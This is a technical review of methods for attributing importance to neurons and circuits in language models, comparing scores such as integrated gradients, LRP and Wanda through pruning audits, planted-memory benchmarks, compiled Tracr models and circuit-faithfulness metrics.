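NeurGrad has the highest correlation in every model. It is also faster than IG, taking 0.16 seconds on Llama 2-7B compared with 19 seconds. But IG has the smaller average error in three of the six models where both ran, and in Llama 3.1-8B its error is about half of NeurGrad's.

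It is unclear why the sign correction is needed. For a smooth function, the slope for small shifts is the gradient, and the researchers define it that way when they explain why neurons are linear. Yet in BERT the plain gradient has a correlation of about −0.9 with the measured slopes. The experiment may have counted a shift as positive when it moved an activation further from zero. Most of BERT's activations are probably slightly negative because of its activation function, so most slopes would then have the opposite sign to the gradient. In Llama, positive and negative activations are more evenly mixed, which would bring the correlation close to zero.

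If this is right, NeurGrad predicts the effect of increasing an activation's magnitude. Multiplying NeurGrad by |a| gives the simple gradient score, a · ∂p/∂a. The plain gradient is the right score for predicting the effect of adding 0.1 to a negative activation.

The comparison may also be unfair to IG. As usually defined, IG estimates the total effect of raising an activation from zero, so a neuron with a large activation can have a high score even if its slope is small. A fairer test would compare both scores with the measured effect of setting activations to zero.

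In a second test, the researchers selected the top 1, 4 or 16 neurons by each score and shifted them to raise the right word's probability. The neurons selected by NeurGrad raised it most. One reason is that the researchers' versions of IG and of a fourth score, which is based on increases in log-probability, selected only neurons with a positive effect and missed the half with a negative effect.

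### Many neurons and large shifts

Removing a skill usually means changing many neurons at once, so summing the scores of individual neurons predicts the result only if their effects add up. The researchers shifted up to 4,096 random neurons together and compared the measured effect with the sum of the NeurGrad predictions. For shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation between the two was at least 0.7 in both BERT-base and Llama 2-7B. It was lower for larger groups and larger shifts, but still above 0.5 in Llama 2-7B with 4,096 neurons and shifts of up to 2.

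We can see why from the second-order approximation of the output, where gᵢ is the gradient for neuron i, Δᵢ its shift and Hᵢⱼ a measure of how neurons i and j interact:

F(a + Δ) ≈ F(a) + Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ

A gradient score includes only the first sum. Doubling every shift doubles that sum but quadruples the second. The number of interactions also grows quickly with the number of neurons. For example, 4,096 neurons form about 8.4 million pairs.

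The effect of removing a single neuron is sometimes too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated feed-forward neurons in a model that has 250,880 of them and measured the change in loss on step-by-step reasoning. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, smaller than the 0.0001 effect of a change the size of a rounding error. Neuron rankings from two halves of the examples had a correlation of only 0.059.

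In a further test on 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum of the single-neuron effects was negative for every group, but the effect of ablating the whole group was positive for 90% of them and typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Interactions between neurons may explain some of this, but so may rounding errors that add up over 100 measurements. In either case, we can't use single-neuron ablations in this model to check whether a score that takes little compute is right.

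### Skills in the slopes

The researchers found skill neurons using NeurGrad, which gives each neuron a separate slope for each answer option. A neuron ranks highly if the right option consistently has the highest slope, or consistently the lowest. The researchers then answer new questions by taking a vote among the top-ranked neurons. Their benchmark, MCEval8K, has 22 multiple-choice tasks, from part-of-speech tagging to detecting toxic comments, with up to 8,000 questions each.

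In Llama 2-7B, the best accuracy required at most 256 neurons on 17 of the tasks, and at least 512 on news topics and three tests of factual or commonsense knowledge. Many lower-ranked neurons were also useful. When the researchers built classifiers from groups of 64 neurons progressively lower in the ranking, accuracy declined only gradually, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than guessing.

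On a yes-or-no task, 97% of neurons had slopes of opposite sign for "yes" and "no". This is weaker evidence about the neurons than it may seem. Opposite signs are almost inevitable if the two words share nearly all of the probability, because raising the probability of one then lowers that of the other.

Slopes were also 5.4 times larger on average when the prompt included worked examples, which the researchers interpret as a sign that examples activate skill neurons. But the slope of a probability depends on the probability itself. If z is the log-odds of an answer, then

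∂p/∂a = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂a

If worked examples raised an answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.5, the slope of that probability would become 5.3 times larger even if the neuron's effect on the log-odds stayed the same. Measuring slopes in log-odds would remove this increase.

### Removing rows from either end of a ranking

Eswar, Seth and colleagues tested rankings on a much larger scale in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They compared the five named scores with a random ranking and with a consensus score, which averages each row's rank under IG and LRP. They used three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed the scores on 128 short Wikipedia passages, then zeroed between 5% and 90% of the rows, starting with those ranked either least or most important. After each removal, they measured the model's perplexity on other Wikipedia text, without retraining.

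They call a score faithful if zeroing its top-ranked rows has the intended effect and zeroing random rows from the same layers doesn't. They don't claim that the selected rows are necessary or unique. Their main measure, the validity gap, is

Gap(S, k) = PPL_top(S, k) − PPL_bottom(S, k)

where the two terms are the perplexities after removing the top and the bottom k% of rows according to score S. A good score should have a large gap, because removing "important" rows should do much more damage than removing "unimportant" ones.

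The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows removed. The intact model's perplexity is 10.6. Rank stability is the correlation between the scores from 8 passages and those from all 128. The last column is the difference in loss per token, which equals the difference between the natural logarithms of the two perplexities.

| Score | Rank stability | Bottom 30% removed | Top 30% removed | Validity gap | Difference in loss |
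|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | −0.2 |
| Weight magnitude | – | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 0.98 million | 0.7 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.62 million | 1.0 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.79 million | 1.9 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 9.2 |
| IG | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 9.6 |
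| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million | 10.1 |

Eight passages are enough to reproduce the ranking by mean activation almost exactly, but removing the rows it ranks as unimportant raises Llama 3's perplexity to 139,874. That is worse than giving every token in its vocabulary of about 128,000 the same probability. In Qwen3-8B, the ranking by mean activation was also stable (0.995), but removing its lowest-ranked rows gave a perplexity of 65,913, compared with 229 for IG.

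More data doesn't solve the problem. As the number of passages increased from 8 to 128, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity after removal by Wanda scores rose from about 197,000 to 360,000, while its perplexity after removal by IG scores fell from 123 to 98. Rankings by mean activation and by IG have a correlation of −0.44, so many of the rows with the lowest mean activation rank high by IG.

Some of this failure may come from ranking rows from all layers and matrix types together, since their typical activations may differ for reasons unrelated to importance. Some may also come from using Wanda to remove whole rows, when it was designed to remove individual weights.

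### What the audit leaves open

The rows in this audit are rows of weight matrices, not individual feed-forward neurons. In Llama's gated layers, two rows produce each neuron's activation, and zeroing either one sets that activation to zero. These rows make up two thirds of the total. The rest belong to attention or to the matrix that writes the layer's output, where each row combines all the neurons to produce one output coordinate. Removing a random 30% of rows would therefore disable about half of the feed-forward neurons (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) and also damage attention and the layer's output.

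The validity gap also depends mostly on how badly a broken model performs. For all seven scores, removing the top 30% of rows makes Llama-3.1-8B worse than uniform guessing, so it hardly matters whether the perplexity is 1 million or 8 million. LRP has by far the largest gap at 30% only because removing its top rows gives the highest perplexity. When the top 35% are removed, LRP's perplexity falls to 1.40 million and IG's rises to 1.82 million, so LRP loses its lead. The difference in loss gives less weight to these extremes, and by that measure LRP ranks below both IG and the consensus even at 30%.

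Whether rows can be removed harmlessly is the more useful test, and on it LRP does much worse than IG in this model. With 10% of rows removed, perplexity is 219 for LRP, 18.3 for IG and 16.2 for the consensus. With 30% removed, LRP does better than IG in the two smallest Llama models but worse in the three larger ones. Removing 30% does harm even with the consensus, the best score. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight tests falls from 67% to 39%, and broken models score around 30%.

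Gemma-3-12B is an exception to the general pattern. Removing the bottom 10% of its rows by mean activation or Wanda left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the bottom 10% by IG raised it to 57.1 and by LRP to 36.3. With mean activation, however, perplexity rose to 680 at 15% and about 39 trillion at 20%. A score that takes little compute can thus rank some useless rows correctly at the bottom and still rank essential rows just above them.

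Sudden collapses like this suggest that a few rows may determine the result. Ji and colleagues disabled a Llama model by zeroing 90 keystone neurons. If similar rows are responsible here, the test mainly measures whether a score keeps them from being removed, and is a poor measure of how well the score orders the other rows.

### What the consensus adds

This audit tests whether agreement between methods helps by removing neurons and measuring the effect, whereas voting between methods treats agreement itself as evidence. The table gives the perplexity after removing the 30% of neurons that each ranking places lowest in importance.

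| Rows removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of LRP and IG | 66 | 187 |
| IG | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows, as many per layer as IG | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, as many per layer as LRP | 459 | 649 |
| LRP ranks averaged with shuffled IG ranks | 119 | 276 |
| Rows in the bottom 30% of both | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Only in LRP's bottom 30% | 28 | 63 |
| Only in IG's bottom 30% | 28 | 42 |

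Eswar and colleagues compare the random rows with the consensus and conclude that choosing the right layers doesn't explain why the consensus succeeds. Comparing the random rows with the individual scores tells us more. Removing the rows IG selects does far less damage than removing random rows from the same layers, so IG identifies dispensable rows within each layer. Removing the rows LRP selects does more damage than removing random ones from the same layers, in both models, so LRP's very large advantage over a fully random ranking must come from how many rows it takes from each layer.

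The result with shuffled ranks also complicates the case for agreement. Averaging LRP's ranking with a shuffled version of IG's reduced Llama's perplexity from 830 to 119, and using IG's real ranking reduced it further to 66. Most of the improvement over LRP alone therefore didn't require any information from IG. Perhaps LRP ranks a few essential rows near the bottom, and almost any change to its ranking saves some of them from removal.

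Eswar and colleagues also suggest that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal, because removing the rows found only in LRP's bottom list did less damage than removing the consensus rows (a perplexity of 28 against 66 in Llama). But the two sets differ in size. The overlap between LRP and IG implies that the rows unique to each method's list make up only about 10% of all rows. Removing 10% of rows by consensus gives a perplexity of 16 in Llama and 29 in Qwen, which is lower than the perplexity after removing either set of disputed rows.

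Removing the shared rows seemed to do almost no harm, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. A row whose average position is in the lowest 15% must be in the lowest 30% of both lists, so the shared set should contain all of the bottom 5% of the consensus ranking. Yet removing just that 5% raised Llama's perplexity to 12.6, more than removing the whole shared set did. The shared set may have been smaller than the overlap figures imply.

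### Distribution shift

The damage in this audit might come from the unfamiliar states that Pochinkov and colleagues warned about, rather than from the loss of anything important. Some researchers avoid this problem by retraining the model after each removal, but a retrained model may learn to do the task another way.

Eswar and colleagues reply that both halves of the validity gap involve zeroing the same number of rows, so any general shock cancels out when one subtracts them. This doesn't work for perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Suppose a general shock adds c to the loss in both cases, and removing important rows adds a further d. If L is the original loss, the gap is

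e^(L + c + d) − e^(L + c) = e^(L + c)(e^d − 1)

so the shock multiplies the gap by e^c. In the difference in loss, c does cancel, provided that the two removals cause equal shocks. They may not, because rows with large outputs disturb the later layers more.

Random rankings give only weak support to a further argument, that zeroing rows doesn't create a positive gap by itself. The argument relies on the gap for random rankings being near zero or below it. That gap is about −117,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, −5 million in Qwen3-8B and −3 billion in Gemma-3-12B, and it is positive in Llama-3.2-3B. Since neither end of a random ranking is more important, these values are noise from broken models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the noise is about 15% as large as the gap for mean activation.

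The results for harmless removal are less vulnerable to this objection, because unfamiliar states can explain why a model fails but not why it still works after losing many rows. The low perplexities for IG and the consensus are therefore good evidence that the removed rows were mostly dispensable. However, this evidence is specific to zeroing, which may favour IG because its baseline was also zero.

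The remaining arguments depend on a separate test. Eswar and colleagues used the scores to find rows whose removal changes one behaviour while largely preserving the model's fluency. Removing random rows from the same layers did not produce the same change. IG and LRP selected largely different sets of rows, but removing either set had much the same effect, so neither is the only set that produces the change.

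## Models in which the responsible neurons are known

In naturally trained models, the responsible neurons aren't known in advance, but researchers can build a known mechanism into a model themselves. They either train a few chosen neurons to do something new or build a whole model that implements a known program, then count how many parts of the mechanism a scoring method finds.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

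Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted single sentences. They used 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained on older text. They call this test the INJ benchmark, and it has four steps:

1. Take a fresh copy of the model for each sentence and choose 1% or 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons at random, across all layers.
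2. Train only the output vectors Vᵢ of those neurons on the sentence, until the average loss per token is below 0.05. The model then gives each correct token a probability of about 95%.
3. Score all neurons with the method under test, and select the top k% in every layer.
4. Compute the recall, which is the share of the planted neurons that the method selected:

Recall = |planted ∩ selected| / |planted|

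The sentence was not in the model's earlier training data and every other weight stayed frozen, so the model's memory of the sentence must depend on the changed vectors. When k equals the planted share, the number of selected neurons is about the same as the number of planted neurons, so recall roughly equals precision, the share of selected neurons that are correct.

Chang and colleagues tested five methods: integrated gradients (IG), Activations, Zero-Out, Slimming and Hard Concrete. Activations multiplies a neuron's absolute activation by the length of its output vector and averages the result over the tokens. Zero-Out sets each neuron to zero in turn and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises. Slimming and Hard Concrete come from research on pruning.

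### Learning which neurons to keep

Slimming multiplies each neuron's activation by a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1. All masks start at 1, the model's weights stay frozen, and training minimises

loss on the sentence + λ Σᵢ mᵢ

The second term pushes every mask towards 0, and the first counteracts this for neurons the model needs to reproduce the sentence. Each neuron's score is its final mask value.

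Many masks end up somewhere between 0 and 1, although the purpose is to decide whether to keep a neuron or drop it. Hard Concrete addresses this by making the mask random. For each neuron, it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

m̂ᵢ = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + log mᵢ)/β)

m̄ᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2m̂ᵢ − 0.1))

Here σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and m̄ᵢ is the mask. The second line sets every m̂ᵢ below about 0.08 to 0 and every one above about 0.92 to 1. The penalty is the sum of the probabilities that the masks are not zero, so a mask of 0.3 adds as much to it as a mask of 1. The final score is σ(log mᵢ), which equals mᵢ/(1 + mᵢ).

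Chang and colleagues believe both methods work well because they adjust all the masks together. In the toy network with capped evidence, for example, Zero-Out would give both A and B a score of 0. Slimming would lower the two masks until they add up to 1, leaving each at 0.5. Hard Concrete would tend to keep one neuron and drop the other, as the lasso does, so it would find only one of the two.

### How many planted neurons the methods found

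The table gives the recall when k equals the planted share, and the time each method takes for one text on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Method | GPT2-XL, 0.1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 1% planted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slimming | 35.4% | 48.5% | 39.9% | 12 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 46.4% | 36.8% | 1 minute |
| Activations | 7.5% | 34.0% | 7.9% | 0.3 seconds |
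| IG | 13.8% | 29.3% | 12.8% | 43 minutes |
| Zero-Out | 14.3% | not run | not run | 8.5 hours |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | – |

Every method does far better than chance, but even the best ones miss about half of the planted neurons. Selecting five times as many neurons raises Hard Concrete's recall in Pythia-6.9B from 46.4% to 82.3%, but then only about 16% of the selected neurons are correct.

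Part of the shortfall comes from the test. The planted neurons are spread at random over the layers, but each method must select the same number in every layer. In GPT2-XL, which has 6,400 neurons per layer, a layer contains 6.4 planted neurons on average, but some layers contain ten and others three. Even with a perfect ranking, selecting six or seven neurons from each layer would give a recall of only 81% to 88%.

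Zero-Out's result matters most for judging whether removal can be used to check other scores. Zero-Out directly measures the effect of removing each neuron, yet it found only 14.3% of the planted neurons in GPT2-XL. IG found almost as many, 13.8%, so a better estimate of single-neuron effects would probably not have helped much. In the smallest model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Zero-Out found 54.1% of the planted neurons, close to Slimming's 58.9%. The reliability of single removals can therefore vary widely between models.

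Whether Activations or IG finds more of the planted neurons also depends on how many are planted. In Pythia-6.9B, IG finds more when 1% of neurons are planted (12.8% against 7.9%), but Activations finds more when 0.1% are (34.0% against 29.3%). One possible reason is that the Activations score includes the length of the output vector. When a tenth as many vectors have to hold the sentence, training must change each of them more, and may make them unusually long. The score would then partly detect an effect of planting that naturally learned skills wouldn't produce. Ranking neurons by vector length alone, without any text, would test this.

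The answer key may also include neurons that don't help the model produce the sentence. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the model might not use every vector they trained, especially when they trained 1% of the vectors. The gradient for an output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation, so a chosen neuron that is almost inactive on the sentence contributes little. A method that correctly ignored this neuron would have lower recall.

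### Deleting text that models memorised on their own

Chang and colleagues also tested the same methods on natural memories. For each Pythia model, they collected 505 passages that the model could continue almost word for word. For GPT2-XL, they found 105 by hand, including poems, software licences and postal addresses. In this test, called the DEL benchmark, they set the top 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons for one passage to zero in every layer except the lowest, where zeroing damages all memories. They then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in the others.

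The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B, as the fall in accuracy in percentage points. Accuracy was close to 100% to begin with.

| Method | Target passage, 0.1% zeroed | Target passage, 0.5% zeroed | Other passages, 0.5% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 24.1 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| IG | 16.9 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 11.5 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

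Zeroing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens, but it also damaged the model's memory of other passages. In GPT2-XL, the damaged passages were often related to the target. Removing the neurons for one address harmed memory of other addresses, and there was similar overlap between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may have selected the wrong neurons, or the model may store related passages in the same neurons. Planting two related sentences in separate sets of neurons would show whether the methods can distinguish related passages that are stored separately.

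### Do the two tests agree?

Chang and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks rank the methods consistently. If so, researchers could use removal to compare methods in natural models, where they have no answer key. But the claim covers only the damage to the target passage, and even there it doesn't always hold:

| | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, planted neurons found | Hard Concrete, Slimming, Zero-Out, IG, Activations |
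| GPT2-XL, damage to target | Hard Concrete, Slimming, Zero-Out, IG, Activations |
| Pythia-6.9B, planted neurons found | Slimming, Hard Concrete, Activations, IG |
| Pythia-6.9B, damage to target | Hard Concrete, Slimming, IG, Activations |

These rankings are for 0.1% of neurons in both tests. In GPT2-XL, the two tests rank the methods identically. In Pythia-6.9B, they disagree on the order of two of the six pairs of methods, so the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is only (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

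Counting the damage to other passages changes the order of the methods again. Zeroing the 0.5% of Pythia-6.9B's neurons that IG selects lowers accuracy on the target passage by 6.6 points for every point lost on the other passages. The ratio is 4.3 for Slimming, 3.9 for Hard Concrete and 3.3 for Activations. A researcher who cares about specificity would therefore choose IG, although it found the fewest planted neurons in this model.

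In both tests, the two pruning methods beat IG, and the difference was statistically significant in nearly all comparisons. Removing neurons can therefore reveal large differences between methods, but when the differences are small, it is not a reliable substitute for knowing which neurons are responsible.

A more direct comparison would run both tests on the planted models and check whether selections with more planted neurons also do more damage to the sentence. Zeroing isn't ideal for this because it also removes whatever the neurons did before the planting. Restoring the neurons' original output vectors would remove only the new memory.

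### Compiling a program into a transformer

A researcher can avoid the uncertainty about which trained vectors matter by writing all the weights directly. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns programs into transformers. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. One example computes how many of the tokens so far are "x":

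is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

frac_prevs = the average of is_x over this and all earlier positions

For the input "x a c x", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler first converts the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It translates operations on a single position into feed-forward blocks, and operations that combine positions into attention blocks. It then assigns the blocks to layers, gives each variable its own part of the hidden state, and fills in the weight matrices.

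The compiled example has two attention blocks and two feed-forward blocks. The first feed-forward block computes is_x and the second attention block computes the average. The other two blocks do nothing, so an interpretability method that assigns importance to either one is wrong. Because the compiler sets every weight, the correct answer can also be known for single neurons.

However, compiled models are unusually easy to interpret because most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction in the hidden state. A method could therefore succeed on them and fail on a trained network.

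### Training a more natural model around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, tried to keep the known circuit while making the weights more natural. They train a new transformer to imitate a compiled one, including its response to swaps. A swap replaces a component's activations with those from another input. Here a component is a whole attention head or feed-forward block. The training combines three requirements:

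- Without a swap, the new model must give the right answer.
- If the swapped component belongs to the circuit, the new model must give the same output as the compiled model does after the corresponding swap.
- If the swapped component doesn't belong to the circuit, the answer must not change.

Suppose the input is "x a c x" and we swap in the is_x values from "c a x x", which are 0, 0, 1, 1. The new model should output 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. If we instead swap the values of a head outside the circuit, the output should remain 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Gupta and colleagues found that without this last requirement, components outside the intended circuit also affected the output.

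The resulting collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for picking out the recipient in a sentence. Their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained models. The main evaluation used 16 of them, all of which responded correctly to every kind of swap in validation.

Even in these models, the circuit is known only with respect to the intervention used in training. In one of the 16 models, swapping the circuit's components changed every output and replacing them with their averages changed 22%, but zeroing them changed none. In another, swapping components outside the circuit or replacing them with their averages had no effect, but zeroing a typical one changed 75% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues say that their circuits may not be entirely true, but also that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable. The training allows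 components outside the circuit to make a constant contribution, which zeroing removes. Someone who tested these models only by zeroing could therefore identify the wrong circuit.

### How circuit-finding methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested methods that look for the connections between components. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on one connection at a time and dropping the connection if the output hardly changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to connections, and EAP-IG combines EAP with integrated gradients. Subnetwork probing learns masks, as Slimming and Hard Concrete do.

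ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing on components was clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004), and plain EAP performed poorly. This nearly reverses the result for planted sentences, where learned masks easily beat IG. The tasks and units differ, but the method of planting may also matter. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect accuracy. Such small gradients would put gradient methods at a disadvantage.

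In August 2026, Tan and colleagues extended the collection and reran these methods on 16 models, 15 of them from the original collection. The AUROC here compares the scores of connections inside and outside the circuit. For precision and recall, each method could select at most as many connections as the true circuit has. The last column shows how well the selected connections preserve the model's behaviour across ten circuit sizes, where values near 1 are good. Values in that column are averages over the models, and the other figures are medians.

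| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.831 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.861 |

This time EAP did well at finding the circuit, so its earlier failure may be due more to the choice of models and measures than to the method. The ranking also depends on how one computes the AUROC, since EAP-IG takes the lead from ACDC if one uses only ten circuit sizes instead of every possible cut-off.

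Preserved behaviour can't replace a known circuit as a test of whether a method finds the right connections. Subnetwork probing preserves behaviour much better than EAP (0.952 against 0.831), but EAP finds more of the true connections. Masks trained to preserve behaviour can do so through connections outside the planted circuit.

A score can also have a high AUROC and still select poorly. The median model has 262 connections, and the median circuit contains 5.7% of a model's connections, or about 15 of 262. With an AUROC of 0.95, an average of 5% of the 247 connections outside the circuit rank above each true connection. That is about 12, enough to fill most of a list of 15. The problem is far greater for neurons. If 100 of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 feed-forward neurons were responsible for a skill, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that, on average, nearly 23,000 irrelevant neurons ranked above each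 relevant one.

Tan and colleagues also used the known circuits from 25 models to train a graph neural network, which passes information between related connections, and applied it to the 16 other models. Its median AUROC was 0.946 with the ten circuit sizes, but its precision was only 0.53 when it could select no more connections than the true circuit has. Because it was trained only on planted circuits, it may have learned regularities that don't exist in other circuits.

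The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of the original models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. Adding new models was difficult because 21 of 30 candidates did not reproduce their programs after training.

### Planting a skill in a pretrained model

The small models in these collections perform one algorithm each. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) planted algorithms in GPT-2-large, which already had general language abilities. The three algorithms check whether brackets balance, count the letter x, and add two numbers. The researchers trained the model on each task while requiring a linear map of its hidden states to match the hidden states of a compiled program. Another loss term kept the model's predictions on ordinary web text close to the original ones.

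Accuracy rose from 0% to 99.9% on brackets, from 0% to 99.2% on counting and from 0.1% to 95.0% on addition. Adding noise to the planted part of the hidden state did more damage than adding it in random directions, so the model was using that part.

It is less certain that the model had adopted the whole algorithm. On bracket sequences three times as long as those in training, it scored 98.5%, compared with 88.6% for a model trained on the task alone. But it added four-digit numbers correctly only 0.9% of the time, and on longer counting problems it scored 2.8%. The compiled programs themselves could not handle some of these tests, but Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model doesn't represent the same variables on very unfamiliar inputs.

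They suggest using such models to benchmark interpretability methods but don't do so in their experiments. The planted variables also occupy directions in the hidden state rather than chosen feed-forward neurons, so there is no list of skill neurons to find.

### From planted mechanisms to natural skills

Success on a planted mechanism is weak evidence that a method will find natural skill neurons. Chang and colleagues chose neurons at random, whereas ordinary training can build on neurons that already respond to something useful. Natural models also contain backup components and several copies of one signal. Gupta and colleagues' training discourages this redundancy by penalising any effect on the answer from outside the circuit.

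Gupta and colleagues argue that failure is more informative than success, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with one task won't give faithful results in a large one. This is plausible if the failure comes from the method. But if a gradient score fails because planting the circuit made the gradients small, it might still work in a model with ordinary gradients.

Memorised text also differs from a skill, because a model can recall a sentence without being able to do anything new. Predictivity and correlation with an auxiliary metric both need many examples with different labels or losses. A single sentence doesn't provide these, so the planted-sentence test can't evaluate either score.

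One could adapt the test by training a random 0.1% of neurons on a skill the model lacks, such as checking brackets. For the test to be fair, the training would have to change the neurons' input weights as well as their output vectors. A neuron's activation depends on its input weights and on earlier layers, so if only the output vectors were trained, activations in the lowest layer containing trained neurons would stay exactly the same. Predictivity and correlation would then give the neurons in that layer the same scores before and after they acquired the skill.

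## Judging neurons as parts of a circuit

When neurons interact, their individual effects don't sum to their combined effect. Suppose neuron A is active when a review contains "not", neuron B is active when it contains "bad", and the network needs both to recognise the phrase "not bad", so it outputs the smaller of the two activations. In another network, A and B are copies of each other and the output is the larger of the two activations. The table shows how much the output changes if we switch off neurons when both start at 1, or switch on neurons when both start at 0.

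| Network | Switch off A or B | Switch off both | Switch on A or B | Switch on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not bad" (smaller activation) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies (larger activation) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the "not bad" network, switching on either neuron alone does nothing, but switching on both produces the entire output. A score based on switching neurons on would therefore give both a zero. With the copies, a score based on switching neurons off makes the same mistake. The size of the error is

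interaction = effect of both − effect of A − effect of B

When neurons are switched off, this value is +1 for the copies and −1 for the "not bad" network, where the two separate scores add up to twice the real effect.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of attention heads in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main group copies the name "Mary", and a backup group takes over if the main one fails. When the researchers replaced each group's activations separately, the main group scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so the backups looked more important. When the researchers also held randomly chosen later components at their normal values, so that those components couldn't compensate, the main group scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

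### Testing a whole set

Researchers can avoid adding up separate scores by testing a set of units directly. Let m be a measure of performance, such as the right answer's lead over a wrong one. Let m(M) be its average in the intact model, m(∅) its average when every unit has a replacement activation, and m(C) its average when only the units in the circuit C keep their real activations. Arora and colleagues use two standard measures:

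Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains without it. (This is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients.) If the lead is 4.5 in the intact model, 0.5 with every unit replaced, 4.1 with only the circuit intact and 0.9 with only the circuit replaced, faithfulness is (4.1 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9 and completeness is (0.9 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.1.

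In the network with copies, A alone has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because B can do the whole task after A is removed. The backup can therefore be detected from completeness but not from faithfulness. A and B together have the ideal values in both networks.

Adding a hundred idle neurons to the pair would leave both values unchanged, so researchers also count the circuit's units or connections. A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Minimality can conflict with completeness. With the copies, the smallest faithful circuit is either A or B, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

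### The MIB summary measures

A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so comparing methods at a single size can mislead. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. The tasks are picking out the recipient in a sentence, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The units are attention heads and whole feed-forward modules, not neurons.

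If f(Cₖ) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, the two summary measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, as is a lower integrated circuit–model distance (CMD). The two metrics can rank methods differently because faithfulness can exceed 1, for example when a circuit leaves out components that favour the wrong answer. A method with a faithfulness of 1.4 at nearly every circuit size has a CPR of about 1.4 and a CMD of about 0.4. A method with a faithfulness of 0.8 has a CPR of 0.8 and a CMD of 0.2, which is a worse CPR but a better CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help with a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including what hurts performance.

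Both measures give little weight to small circuits. Half of each score comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections, and less than 1% comes from circuits with up to 1% of them. This matters for skill neurons, which usually make up a tiny share of the model. Even the smallest size on this scale, 0.1%, would be 459 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

To check their results on real circuits, Mueller and colleagues also use a model with a planted mechanism, built the same way as the models in InterpBench.

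### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested circuits of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of subject–verb agreement:

| Prompt | Right verb | Changed prompt | Right verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
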